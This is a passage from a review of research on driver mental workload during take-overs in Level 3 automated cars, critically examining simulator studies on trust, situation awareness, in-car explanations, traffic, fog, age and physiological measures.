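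The experiment was also far simpler than a real take-over, since there was no other traffic and participants did not have to steer or find a hazard. An advantage of 43 milliseconds is tiny compared with a take-over that lasts two or three seconds. A real driver might save more time if the signal shortened the search for the hazard, but could lose time if the signal was wrong or hard to understand.

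### Recovery after the take-over

Workload takes time to return to normal after the driver takes the wheel. In *Effect of Cognitive Load on Drivers' State and Task Performance*, Melnicuk, Thompson and colleagues (2021) measured how long drivers took to settle. They analysed data from 38 people, who each made six short simulator trips in towns and on motorways. During about two and a half minutes of automated driving, the drivers did an easy, medium or hard memory task. After a ten-second countdown, they drove manually for a minute.

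To find the settling time, Melnicuk and colleagues looked for the point at which a measurement levelled off. If a driver drifted towards the centre of the lane for 15 seconds and then stayed there, the settling time would be 15 seconds. The table gives their results for motorway trips, in seconds.

| Measure | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position in the lane | 13 | 17 | 22 |
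| Variation in lane position | Under 5 | Under 5 | 10 |
| Heart rate | 23 | 18 | 16 |
| Heart rate variability | 23 | 19 | 21 |

Drivers took longer to settle in their lane after a harder task. Averaged over all the trips, heart rate settled 20 seconds after the driver gained control, and heart rate variability settled after 23 seconds. Melnicuk and colleagues describe the heart measures as needing 20 to 30 seconds after the request, but this leaves out the ten-second countdown between the request and the driver gaining control.

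The heart measures followed a different pattern from the driving. On the motorway, heart rate settled sooner after a harder task, and in towns it took longest to settle after the medium one. A hard task may already have raised heart rate, so that it changed less at the take-over. The heart results don't show that a demanding task prolongs the driver's mental recovery. Similarly, the difficulty of the memory task in Du's experiment had no significant effect on blinking, skin conductance or heart rate during the take-over.

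The figure of 22 seconds is also inexact, because Melnicuk and colleagues give no margin of error for the settling times and left out the first ten seconds of lane position to exclude initial steering corrections. Average lane position differed by only about 30 millimetres between the easy and hard tasks, which they do not consider dangerous. They reported extremely strong statistical significance for this difference and for a speed difference of 0.4 mph. Such strong significance for such small differences, with only 38 drivers, suggests that the analysis treated the many measurements recorded each second as independent.

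The early weaving is more worrying, because variation in lane position reached almost 0.8 metres in the first ten seconds, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 in normal driving. The take-over was planned, with ten seconds' warning, so weaving could well be worse in an emergency. Melnicuk and colleagues suggest that a car that detects high workload could leave adaptive cruise control or lane-keeping assistance on for longer and hand over full control gradually. The driver would then have fewer things to do at once.

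In the experiment, drivers reported higher workload on a questionnaire when the memory task was harder, but their ratings covered each trip as a whole, not just the take-over.

### Repeated requests

Drivers get better at taking over with practice. Berger and colleagues cite a simulator study in which drivers braked less as they gained experience, and a road study in which they took over faster. In their own experiment, the advantage of an informative signal shrank with practice. The distraction reduced this advantage only after a few trials, and that effect disappeared again in the second half. The researchers had expected it to be strongest at the start, when participants had little practice. None of these results directly shows that workload fell, though it probably does as the steps become familiar.

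Participants get a lot of practice in a short time, which is a problem for nearly all simulator evidence on take-overs. Drivers in Du's study received four requests in each drive of 10 to 20 minutes, and participants in Berger's study responded to 240 in about 100 minutes. In a real Level 3 car, a driver might get one request when leaving the motorway and none at all on many other days.

Researchers use frequent take-over requests because studying them at a realistic rate would take too long. Zhang and colleagues needed 16 take-overs to test each combination once. If each had followed half an hour of automated driving, the session would have lasted more than eight hours. Having each driver take over several times also lets researchers compare conditions within the same person, so they need fewer participants.

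Participants in these experiments know another request is coming soon, so they may keep part of their attention on the road. They also don't have time to become as drowsy as a driver can after an hour of automation. The experiment on adaptive warnings included 16 possible take-overs per session and added false alarms to make the requests less predictable, but the false alarms would not make them rare. Simulator experiments therefore probably underestimate the workload of an unexpected request in everyday driving, especially the driver's first.

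Analysing only the first take-over would avoid the effect of practice within the experiment, but it would discard most of the data. In Zhang's published sequence, the first take-over always combined the same activity, a three-second time budget and a crash ahead, so it could not be used to compare budgets. A better test would give each driver a single request after a long automated drive and vary the time budget between drivers, but it would need many more participants.

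## Experiments on trust, situation awareness and displayed information

A driver's trust in the automation and awareness of the road probably both affect workload, but each could raise or lower it. Suppose two commuters are riding in identical Level 3 cars. One distrusts the car and looks up from her email every few seconds. Checking takes mental effort, but when a take-over request comes, she already knows about the lorry alongside. The other trusts the car and keeps reading. His workload is lower until the request, when he has to take in the whole scene at once. Either driver could have the higher workload over the whole trip.

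Workload could also affect trust and awareness. A driver absorbed in a difficult task has little capacity left for following the traffic, and one who finds the ride tiring may come to trust the car less. Heavy rain could both lower trust and raise workload, without either affecting the other. A correlation between trust and workload is compatible with all of these explanations. To choose between them, researchers have to change one thing for randomly chosen drivers, or for the same drivers in a balanced order, and measure the effect. They can vary the information a car gives and how reliably it drives, but they can't directly set how much a driver trusts the car.

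### Trust and rated workload

*Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) makes the most direct comparison, between 24 drivers who scored higher on a trust questionnaire and 24 who scored lower. None of the 48 had experience of automation. They rode along a monotonous simulated highway for 30 minutes while a tablet on the steering wheel played variety shows or the news, and they had to brake whenever a picture of a pedestrian appeared, every 20 to 100 seconds.

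The high-trust drivers rated their workload at 4.24 on the NASA-TLX's ten-step scales and the low-trust drivers at 4.88, a difference equivalent to about seven points on a 0–100 scale. Nearly all of the difference came from mental demand (3.83 against 5.58) and effort (3.96 against 5.63). This is consistent with low-trust drivers working to monitor the car.

The high-trust drivers were also slower to brake for the pedestrians and missed more of them. Looking at the video would explain this more simply than high workload, which would contradict their own ratings. They watched it for longer than the low-trust drivers did, and across the whole sample, drivers who looked at the road for longer missed fewer pedestrians. Higher trust seems to have gone with both lower workload and less readiness to respond.

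Zhang and colleagues conclude that trust significantly influences workload, but their design can't establish this, because people who trust automation may also be more relaxed and may rate any drive as easy. They also cite pupil size as support, but the test statistic they give for it is far too small to be significant. In addition, the drivers had Level 2 duties, whereas at Level 3 the low-trust drivers' checking would have been optional.

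Two other simulator studies found relationships in the same direction. Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, found a correlation of −0.23 between trust and NASA-TLX scores, so the two shared only about 5% of their variation. Their simulated car was at Level 4 and never needed its driver, so distrustful people had less reason to put effort into supervising it. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) reports that drivers with higher trust paid less attention to monitoring.

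### Changing trust by changing the drive

Trust also varies within a single trip. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) describes a Level 3 simulator experiment in which 40 people took motorway rides of about 15 minutes each, with YouTube available on a tablet. The first ride was sunny and uneventful. The second had heavy rain, poor visibility and four slight swerves towards the lane marking, and participants believed they could lose half their payment if the driving went badly.

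| Measure | Low-risk ride | High-risk ride |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Times the driver took manual control | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Share of looking time spent on the tablet | 42% | 27% |

Even on the sunny ride, participants spent more than half their looking time monitoring the driving, although Level 3 doesn't require it. The researchers had told them that they remained responsible for safety, which may have encouraged this. On the risky ride, participants trusted the car less and monitored the driving even more. This supports the first part of the argument that low trust raises workload by increasing monitoring. Ebinger's team did not measure workload, so the second part, that monitoring raises workload, depends on other research, such as the slower responses of Stapel's Tesla drivers.

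The loss of trust may not have caused the extra monitoring. Rain and the threat of losing money are reasons to watch the road, however much someone trusts the car. Everyone also took the sunny ride first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that growing familiarity should have raised trust on the second ride, so the order would have hidden the effect rather than created it. This seems reasonable. They also note that earlier studies disagree about whether trust and monitoring are correlated.

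In a third ride, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell by roughly a third after the first swerve and recovered once the car was driving reliably again. Monitoring rose and then returned to its earlier level. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, also found that take-overs and malfunctions reduced trust only temporarily, and that telling people openly about the system beforehand could prevent the drop. Any workload from distrust may therefore be concentrated in the minutes after something goes wrong. A trust questionnaire at the end of a drive could miss a temporary drop in trust, just as a NASA-TLX rating can miss a short take-over.

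### Measuring awareness separately from workload

Researchers measure situation awareness in two main ways. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), they pause the simulation and ask drivers what is around the car, what it means and what will happen next. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), drivers rate after the drive how much the situation demanded of their attention, how much attention they had available, and how well they understood what was going on. The SART score is understanding plus available attention minus demand.

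SART is a poor choice for studying the relationship between awareness and workload, because its awareness score adds the driver's ratings of understanding and available attention, then subtracts her rating of demand. A driver who rates understanding at 5, available attention at 4 and demand at 2 scores 7. If a busier road raised only her demand rating, to 4, her score would fall to 5. Her awareness would appear to fall as workload rose, even though she understood the traffic equally well.

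Eye movements are similarly hard to interpret, since some researchers treat infrequent glances at the road as a sign of trust, while others would treat them as a sign that the driver is unaware. Li (2025), in *Effect of Reliability Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, explains that aviation researchers usually infer trust from whether operators respond to alerts and leave the system alone when there is no alert, but that some driver behavior in automated cars does not fit this simple classification.

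Where drivers look may be more informative about their situation awareness than how much they look. Ding, Murzello and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Drivers’ Stationary Gaze Entropy and Situation Awareness*, put each of 48 drivers through eight simulated Level 3 take-overs and asked two SAGAT questions after each one. Drivers who answered better had spread their gaze more evenly over the road, mirrors and dashboard, but the relationship was significant only for the period after they had spotted the hazard. The team report that gaze explained 95% of the variation in scores, but they fitted this line to five points, one for each possible score, so the figure is weak evidence about individual drivers. Scanning widely presumably takes effort, but the team did not measure workload, so it's unclear whether the better-informed drivers had worked harder.

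Indirect evidence suggests that low awareness makes a take-over more demanding. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) cites an experiment by Clark and colleagues in which drivers who managed an unexpected take-over in time had higher awareness and responded faster than those who didn't. This finding concerns performance, which is a weak guide to workload, and Clark's team did not experimentally vary drivers' awareness.

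### Warning drivers about stopped vehicles

A car can raise the driver's awareness by telling them what is ahead. Petersen, Robert and colleagues tested this with 30 drivers in a simulator (*Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, 2019). The car steered and kept its speed on a 70 mph highway, but it could not steer around a stopped vehicle. While it drove, drivers searched for the letter Q among Os on a touchscreen. They earned a point for each completed search, but lost 15 points if they came within 76 metres of a stopped vehicle before changing lanes, and 25 if they hit it or the car had to brake for them. The best scores won cash.

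Each driver made three ten-minute drives, in an order that varied between drivers. On one, the car gave no messages. On another, a voice said "Stopped vehicle ahead" five seconds before the car would reach the stopped vehicle. On the third, the voice said this 6.5 seconds before, then at five seconds added either "Take control now" or "No action needed", depending on which lane the stopped vehicle was in.

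| Measure | No message | Hazard only | Hazard and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust score | 27.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| Understanding of the situation (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Demand on attention (1 to 7) | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Time looking at the road | 18% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Distance from stopped vehicle at lane change (m) | 97 | 130 | 85 |

Both kinds of message raised trust and reduced the time drivers spent looking at the road. Drivers also rated the demand on their attention about half a point lower with either message, and this rating is the closest the experiment came to measuring workload. The comparison of all three conditions narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), but each kind of message differed significantly from no message. Lower demand is plausible, since drivers no longer had to find the stopped vehicles themselves.

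The heart recordings showed no difference between conditions, but they look unreliable. Average heart rate was 110 beats a minute or more, which is high for someone sitting down. The reported heart rate variability, about 600 milliseconds, is longer than the average gap between beats at that rate.

Only the message with an instruction significantly improved drivers' overall awareness, which Petersen and colleagues scored at 7.9, 8.2 and 8.9 across the three conditions. These totals don't follow from the SART formula, which subtracts demand. If one value in the paper is a misprint, they match understanding plus available attention. Subtracting demand would not change the order of the conditions.

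Drivers who trusted the car more completed more letter searches, but only when the message included an instruction. With each step up in information, the increase in searches associated with one extra unit of trust (apparently one standard deviation) grew by 3.8. This is a small effect, since the average was about 143 searches per drive. The messages alone made almost no difference to the number of searches.

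Petersen and colleagues interpret this as a combined effect of trust and awareness. A driver who distrusts the car may gain little from good information because she keeps checking anyway. A driver who trusts the car but lacks information still has to look for stopped vehicles or risk losing points. If so, drivers need both trust and awareness before they can give the other task their full attention. But the drivers rated their trust after each drive, so some may have trusted the car more because the drive had gone well.

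The instruction may also have helped without improving awareness, since a driver who hears "No action needed" can keep searching for Qs without knowing anything about the road. With the instruction, drivers changed lanes an average of 85 metres from the stopped vehicle, close to the 76-metre limit. Petersen's team interpret this waiting as a sign of trust, but the drivers may just have been waiting to hear what to do.

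The condition with an instruction is the most relevant to Level 3, because drivers in the other two conditions had to decide for themselves whether to act. The experiment suggests that trust helps Level 3 drivers concentrate on another task when they can count on a clear request. It doesn't show that a running commentary on the road would help further.

### When an explanation adds to the load

A car can also explain its own behaviour. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, 32 people each made four simulated drives of six to eight minutes, with three surprising events per drive. The car explained its actions seven seconds beforehand or within a second afterwards, asked permission to act, or said nothing. A typical advance explanation was "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."

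Participants trusted the car most when it explained its actions in advance. Explanations given afterwards did not increase trust compared with no explanation. Workload was lowest with advance explanations, but the four conditions did not differ significantly (p = 0.09). Participants had no other task and never had to take over, so their workload was already low, with an average NASA-TLX score of 3.5 out of 20, and had little room to fall. Du's team calculated that they had a 92% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so explanations could still have a small effect on workload.

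Du and colleagues predicted that asking permission would raise workload, since it gives the driver a decision to make. Workload ratings were somewhat higher in that condition, but again not significantly. Each condition also had its own set of events (an abruptly stopped truck, for example, always came with a late explanation), so the events themselves may account for some of the differences in trust.

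Avetisyan's team did find an effect on workload, in the opposite direction. They showed 340 people online six short videos of an automated car behaving unexpectedly, such as stopping for no obvious reason. One group got no explanation. The others got one of three versions, either as text or as text with a voice:

- what the car had detected, such as a running pedestrian
- the same, plus what it meant, such as that the pedestrian intended to cross
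- both of these, plus what might happen, such as a 90% risk of hitting the pedestrian

All three versions of the explanation improved participants' answers to SAGAT questions. Trust and workload were both highest with the second version. Participants rated workload once, at the end, on a driving version of the NASA-TLX. Workload was significantly higher with the second version than with no explanation or the first version, mainly among people who only had text to read. Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that these participants were actively working out what the explanation meant.

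The amount of explanation had a small effect, accounting for about 2% of the variation in workload. Oddly, the third version did not raise workload significantly above the level with no explanation, even though it contained everything in the second and more. Avetisyan's team attribute this to their experimental design. The second and third versions also did not differ significantly from each other, so the safest conclusion is that explanatory text can add a little workload. The experiment provides weaker evidence on whether a voice helps, because the researchers left the question about listening out of the workload score for participants who heard no voice, so the groups' averages covered different questions.

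In this experiment, the group with the highest trust also had the highest workload, whereas Zhang's more trusting drivers reported less workload. The two results are compatible if an explanation raises trust but also takes effort to read. A designer who assumed that higher trust meant lower workload would choose the most demanding of the three explanations.

The findings on information may differ because of what drivers would have done without it. Petersen's drivers were busy with a touchscreen, and a spoken message saved them from looking up. Avetisyan's participants were already watching the road and had no other task, so the text gave them something extra to process. If so, information would lower workload when it replaces a task the driver would otherwise have to do, and raise it when it only adds one. The two experiments were very different, so a proper test would give the same messages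 to drivers with and without another task. *When2Talk* (2026) cites research showing that non-driving activities change how people receive explanations in different forms.

More detail may also raise workload in manual or partly automated driving. According to Avetisyan's team, Koo and colleagues found in 2015 that drivers cooperated most safely with a car that explained both what it was doing and why, but also had the highest cognitive workload. However, Du's team wrote in 2019 that earlier experiments on explanations had not examined workload, and listed only emotional reactions, acceptance and driving performance as Koo's outcomes. The workload claim may therefore be an interpretation of how drivers felt.

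### Vibration cues during a game

Multiple resource theory suggests that a vibration should disturb a visual task less than text does. Pandey's doctoral thesis *Buzz Buzz* (2021) tested this with 134 students who played the smartphone game Fruit Ninja while a simulated Level 4 car drove. Half wore a band on the upper arm that vibrated in one of five patterns 25 seconds before an accident, a traffic jam, roadworks, an animal on the road or a road closure. They had spent ten minutes learning the patterns.

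| Measure | With vibrations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Situations identified, out of 5 | 4.33 | 3.25 |
| Looks at the road | 36 | 134 |
| Games played | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Average game score | 120 | 109 |

Game scores did not differ significantly, and participants did not find the vibrations disruptive. Pandey concludes that vibrations can maintain drivers' awareness without distracting them from what they are doing.

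Pandey did not measure workload, and the game scores are a poor substitute. Students without the vibrations looked up almost four times as often, about once every seven seconds of automated driving, yet played about as well. If nearly a hundred extra looks had no detectable effect on the score, the effort of recognising a vibration probably wouldn't have had one either. The vibrations may well have reduced workload by making most of those looks unnecessary, but the experiment can't confirm this.

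The awareness result is also limited. For students with cues, the screen went blank 20 seconds before the hazard, and they could answer many of the questions by remembering what the pattern meant. They might have known that roadworks were coming without knowing that a lorry was alongside. Two of the patterns were easy to confuse, and students gave fewer correct answers about roadworks, which used one of them. A driver who feels a particular pattern once a month would probably find it harder to recall than someone who learned it that morning, and the effort of recalling it would add to workload as a hazard approached.

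Pandey cites evidence that vibrations can reduce workload in manual driving. In one experiment by Van Erp and Van Veen, drivers following directions had a lower workload with a vibrating seat than with a separate screen, which they had to look away from the road to read. At Level 3, drivers would look away from their email instead, so the benefit of vibration may not be the same size.

### Tested and untested links

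Reviews of this research have mostly focused on questions other than workload. *Driver Situation Awareness for Regaining Control from Conditionally Automated Vehicles* (2025), a systematic review of 34 studies, identified 23 factors that influence awareness during take-overs, grouped under the task and system, the situation, the individual and the non-driving task. Identifying what changes awareness does not establish whether awareness changes workload. *Trust in Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2025), a three-page systematic review, examines trust in terms of how people interact with and rely on the technology.

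The table sorts the links by the strongest evidence for each in the experiments described here.

| Link | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|
| Information changes trust | Tested by assigning information |
| Information changes awareness | Tested by assigning information |
| Information changes workload | Tested by assigning information, with mixed results |
| Poor reliability lowers trust and increases monitoring | Tested by making the car fail |
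| Low trust raises workload | Correlation only |
| Low awareness makes a take-over more demanding | Assumed, with indirect support from performance |

Experiments that randomly assign information to drivers show what effects the information has, but not how it produces them. With Petersen's messages, drivers trusted the car more, looked at the road less and had less demand on their attention. They may have found the drive easier because they trusted the car more, or because they no longer had to search for stopped vehicles, regardless of trust. Experiments that make the car less reliable have the same problem, because a car that swerves both loses the driver's trust and gives the driver more to deal with.

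A better way to isolate trust is to change only what drivers hear before they set off. Researchers have already given Level 3 drivers either a reassuring or a discouraging introduction to the same system, to study how much they relied on it and how they took over. Workload measures would be fairly simple to add. Researchers would need to measure workload separately during the automated ride and the take-over, because trust could plausibly lower it during the ride and raise it during the take-over. They would also need to give the same warning about the car's limits in both introductions. Otherwise the discouraged drivers might simply be better informed about what could go wrong.

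## Comparisons between road conditions and between drivers

A take-over may be harder in city traffic than on an empty motorway, even with the same car, warning and non-driving task, and it may be harder for a driver of 75 than for one of 25. Researchers can compare the roads by testing the same people on both, in a varied order, so that a difference between the roads can't be due to different drivers. They can't assign people an age, and older and younger volunteers may also differ in how much they drive, how cautious they are and how familiar they are with simulators. Any of these differences could be mistaken for an effect of age.

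Most research on both subjects has measured how fast or how safely drivers take over, which is a weak guide to workload.

### Towns and motorways

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks*, had 18 drivers each take over six times in a Level 3 simulator. Each driver listened to music, watched an entertainment video, and read news while summarising it aloud, once on a highway and once on urban roads. The researchers conclude that urban roads led to slower take-overs and higher workload than the highway, and that the news task was the most demanding and left drivers least aware of the situation.

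Little evidence supports the workload conclusion. The team published the workload and awareness ratings only as averages on a chart, without a significance test, and their description of the chart is mostly about the tasks. Workload ratings generally rose from music to video to news on both roads. Drivers also rated their own awareness, so those scores don't show what they knew about the traffic.

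Liu and colleagues did publish effect sizes for take-over times, standardized by how much the difference between two conditions varied from driver to driver. The intervals below are approximations calculated from those effect sizes and the number of drivers.

| Comparison | Drivers with valid data | Effect size | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban slower than highway | 12 | 0.68 | 0.05 to 1.31 |
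| News slower than music | 12 | 0.50 | −0.10 to 1.10 |
| Video slower than music | 12 | 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.91 |
| News slower than video | 13 | 0.09 | −0.46 to 0.63 |

The effect of the road could be anything from negligible to very large. The intervals for the tasks all include zero, which leaves open whether the tasks made a difference. With 12 drivers, an experiment has about a one-in-three chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of 0.5. It would need about 34 drivers for an 80% chance. A sample this small can suggest that urban take-overs are slower, but it can't establish how much slower they are or rank the three tasks. The ranking also differed between the roads, since the slowest take-overs followed the news task on the highway and the video in town.

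A third of the drivers are missing from most of these comparisons. Liu and colleagues also excluded several outliers from the music trials. If the outliers were unusually slow responses, excluding them made music look less disruptive than it was.

The two roads probably differed in more than one way. In interviews, participants said that urban roads were more complex despite the lower speeds, and that a mistake on a highway could have worse consequences. Either the complexity or the consequences could raise workload. Liu's team don't state the time budget or the hazard on each road, so it is unclear whether the urban take-overs were as urgent as the highway ones.

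The Level 2 road experiment by Stapel's team provides better evidence on workload. Both owners and novices rated automated driving as more demanding on the busy ring road than on the quiet motorway. However, those drivers had to watch the traffic, whereas a Level 3 driver who is reading may hardly notice a busy road until the take-over request.

### Traffic density and repetition

Traffic should affect workload most at the take-over. If the next lane is empty, a driver can steer around a broken-down car after a quick look in the mirror. If that lane has 30 vehicles per kilometre, they are about 33 metres apart on average, and the driver has to find a gap or brake.

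Gold, Happee and Bengler (2017), in *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles*, used 753 simulator take-overs to build statistical models of take-over time, smallest time to collision, braking and the probability of a crash. They tested the models on 729 take-overs from five other experiments, mostly by unrelated researchers. The models predicted braking only moderately well, but they predicted the other three outcomes accurately. Accurate prediction across several experiments makes these results more convincing than those of a single experiment.

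Time budget, traffic density and repetition (how many take-overs the driver had already done) strongly influenced performance. The non-driving task, the lane and the driver's age explained only a small part of the variation. They may still matter, because how much a factor explains depends partly on how much the experiments varied it. If traffic ranged from none to dense while the tasks were fairly similar, traffic would explain more of the variation even if a more absorbing task could impair performance just as much.

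*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, supports the finding on repetition. Drivers took over faster if they had already experienced a take-over in the same experiment. Researchers who compare roads therefore have to vary the order in which drivers encounter them, as Liu's team did, or they could mistake an effect of practice for an effect of the road.

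None of these results on traffic and repetition concerns workload. In 2005, Stanton and Young measured workload in drivers using adaptive cruise control and found it was higher at about 15 or 23 vehicles per kilometre than at seven. These drivers were still steering, so the finding applies only loosely to Level 3.

At Level 3, the evidence is physiological. Du and colleagues found that student participants' heart rates rose more often in heavy traffic, which they interpret as a sign that the students were shutting out information because there was too much of it. If they are right, heavy traffic can overload a driver during a take-over, but stress could also explain the rises.

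### Fog and following distance

Peng, Chen and Chen (2022), in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, tested whether fog makes a take-over more dangerous. In a simulator, 30 people watched videos while the car followed another at 80 km/h. The time headway, which is the time the car would need to reach the leading car's current position, was two, three or four seconds. When the take-over request came, the leading car kept its speed, braked gently or braked hard. Each person went through all 18 combinations of weather, headway and braking in random order.

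Drivers pressed the button to take over after 3.12 seconds on average, regardless of the conditions, but how long they then waited before steering or using a pedal differed between conditions. The last column compares the odds of a high-risk take-over, which Peng and colleagues define as coming within 1.5 seconds of a collision. It covers only the take-overs in which the leading car braked.

| Condition | Time from button to first action (s) | Odds of high risk |
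|---|---|---|
| Leading car keeps its speed | 5.29 | – |
| Leading car brakes gently (2 m/s²) | 3.65 | Baseline |
| Leading car brakes hard (4 m/s²) | 2.72 | 2.8 times baseline |
| Two-second gap | 3.35 | Baseline |
| Three-second gap | 4.23 | 0.55 times baseline |
| Four-second gap | 4.09 | 0.19 times baseline |
| Clear weather | 4.07 | No significant difference |
| Fog | 3.71 | No significant difference |

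Drivers acted sooner when the leading car braked hard, but not by enough to offset the danger. The simulated car hit the leading car in 12 of the 360 take-overs in which the leading car braked. A longer gap between the cars helped a great deal, and the system can set that gap before it issues a take-over request.

The null result for fog is less informative than it looks. Drivers could see for 140 metres, and even a four-second gap at 80 km/h is 89 metres, so the car ahead was always visible. The analysis of take-over times also treated all 540 take-overs as if they came from different people, which made a small effect of fog harder to detect.

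Fog may have affected drivers' judgement. When the leading car was three or four seconds ahead and braked gently, more drivers accelerated in fog than in clear weather. Peng and colleagues suggest that these drivers misjudged the distance. However, the overall effect of fog on drivers' responses to gentle braking was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068).

The experiment did not measure workload, so its results can't show whether judging distance takes more effort in fog, though it may well. None of the experiments described here compared daylight with darkness.

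### Workload in older drivers

Khan, Leva and Cromie (2021), in *A systematic review of older drivers in a level 3 autonomous vehicle*, reviewed research on older drivers' perceived workload and take-overs. They thought Level 3 could help older people stay mobile, but were concerned that declining cognitive, perceptual and motor capacities could make take-overs difficult for them.

The most detailed workload comparison comes from Li, Blythe and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of the effects of age-friendly human-machine interfaces*. They tested 39 drivers aged 60 to 81 and 37 aged 20 to 35 in a Level 3 simulator. The drivers read aloud from a tablet for a minute, then had 20 seconds to take over and pass a stationary car. Each driver tried four versions of the automated vehicle's messages in random order and rated workload on the unweighted NASA-TLX after each.

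| Information from the car | Older drivers | Younger drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-over request only | 31.6 | 24.7 | 6.9 |
| Request followed by the reason for it | 30.9 | 29.6 | 1.3 |
| Mode and speed before the request | 27.8 | 25.3 | 2.5 |
| Mode and speed before, reason after | 25.8 | 24.5 | 1.3 |

(Li and colleagues print the older drivers' second score again in place of their fourth. The 25.8 follows from the other averages they report.)

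Overall, older drivers rated their workload three points higher than younger drivers did, with an interval from 0.2 to 5.8. Most of that gap came from the version with only the request. Every driver tried every version, so this part of the study is a proper experiment, and it shows that the car's messages can change the gap between age groups. However, giving only the reason raised younger drivers' workload by about five points.

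The reason older drivers reported more workload is harder to identify. Li's team recruited them through a user group for older drivers and in the local community, but found most of the younger ones at a university. Among the older drivers, 59% drove over 6,000 miles a year, compared with 24% of the younger ones. If regular driving makes take-overs easier, the workload gap between older and younger drivers with equal mileage could be larger than three points. Unfamiliarity with the simulator is a less likely explanation here than in most studies, because everyone had taken part in two earlier experiments by the same team. However, older people who volunteer for three experiments are probably fitter and keener than average.

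Some of the extra workload may come from the non-driving task. *Age-Related Differences in the Cognitive, Visual, and Temporal Demands*, a study of in-vehicle displays that did not involve Level 3, found that older drivers rated tasks such as texting and entering a destination as more demanding than younger drivers did. The difference was equivalent to about six points out of 100. Li's drivers rated each session as a whole, so their scores don't separate the workload of reading from that of the take-over.

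### Why findings on age and take-overs disagree

The older drivers in Li's study took 0.37 seconds longer than the younger drivers to get their eyes, hands and feet into position, and they steered less steadily. But on average, both groups started steering or braking at about the same time. The meta-analysis of 129 studies found no consistent effect of age on take-over time. *Driver Behaviour in Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (Khan, 2025) found that older adults responded more slowly in laboratory tests but took over about as well as younger drivers in a simulator.

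Li's results suggest that studies may disagree about the effect of age partly because they used different warnings. When the warning was only a request to take over, older drivers took 4.46 seconds to act and younger drivers took 3.09. When it included both kinds of added information, older drivers were slightly faster, at 3.12 seconds against 3.40 for younger drivers.

Drivers also adapt, and Khan thinks the older participants probably compensated by driving more slowly. Li and colleagues describe an experiment by Körber and colleagues in which older drivers braked harder and more often than younger ones and stayed further from a collision. Harder braking could count as a worse take-over or a more careful one, depending on the measure. In an experiment by Clark and Feng, drivers chose their own activities. The younger drivers tended to use electronic devices and the older ones preferred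 to talk to the researcher, so comparing the age groups is partly comparing those activities.

In an earlier experiment by Li's team, bad weather made younger drivers' take-overs slower and worse. Older drivers' take-overs were already slower and took no longer in bad weather, but their quality fell substantially. Take-over time alone would have suggested that weather affects younger drivers more.

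"Older" also covers a wide range of ages. *Should older people be considered a homogeneous group* (2021) reports that drivers aged 60 to 69 performed better than those aged 70 and over. Most of these results also come from short drives. *Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving* (2025), a literature review, lists age among the influences on how drowsy drivers become, but one minute of automation is too short to show this effect.

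### Abilities that vary within an age group

Age may matter mainly because it is a rough guide to abilities such as memory and coordination. *Highly automated driving* (2025) tested these abilities directly in 113 drivers aged 20 to 60. After about six minutes of reading, the drivers had eight seconds to avoid a stationary car while two faster cars approached in the next lane, one of them soon hidden in the blind spot. The researchers tried to predict which drivers would crash, using nine tests of thinking and attention as well as age and driving experience.

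The best model correctly predicted whether a driver would crash about 71% of the time. In an earlier study with a similar scenario, 59% of drivers crashed, so predicting a crash for every driver would have been right 59% of the time. The model's improvement over that baseline is useful but modest. Good spatial working memory, which holds locations in mind for a few seconds, was the best sign that a driver would avoid a crash, followed by hand-eye coordination and annual mileage. Age was not among the key factors, though nobody in the model's sample was over 60.

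Drivers who were better at suppressing distractions crashed more often. The researchers suggest that these drivers concentrated so hard on the reading that they found it harder to switch away from it. Which abilities help may also depend on what the driver was doing beforehand. According to the same paper, *Age-related effects of executive function on takeover performance in automated driving* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested 35 young and 35 elderly people and linked steadier lane-keeping after a non-driving task to mental flexibility. When there was no such task, people with better working memory tended to take over better.

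The outcomes predicted in these studies are crashes and control of the car. If workload is demand divided by capacity, a driver with a poor working memory should also find the same take-over more demanding, even when it ends safely. Researchers could test this with little more than the memory tests and a workload rating straight after the take-over.

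## Physiological signals as evidence of workload

A questionnaire measures workload after the fact, and a detection response task gives the driver an extra job. Researchers can avoid both problems by recording signals from a driver's heart, skin, breathing, eyes or brain throughout a drive. These signals are indirect evidence of mental workload, because the bodily changes they show often accompany mental effort but also have other causes.

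### From a bodily change to a workload estimate

The autonomic nervous system controls the heart, sweat glands and pupils without conscious effort. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for action by speeding up the heart and producing sweat, while its parasympathetic branch slows the heart. Mental effort tends to shift the balance towards the sympathetic branch, as do fear and climbing stairs.

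Researchers have linked physiological signals to workload by giving people harder tasks and recording which signals change. Using a signal to measure workload reverses this reasoning, because the researcher infers from the change that the task was hard. In an invented example, a driver's heart rate rises in 80% of minutes with high workload and, because of stress or talking, in 40% of other minutes. If a quarter of all minutes have high workload, 100 minutes will include 20 rises during high workload and 30 at other times. Only 20 of the 50 rises, or 40%, would then indicate high workload.

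| Signal | Usual sign of higher workload | Other causes of the same change |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Rises | Stress, speaking, physical effort |
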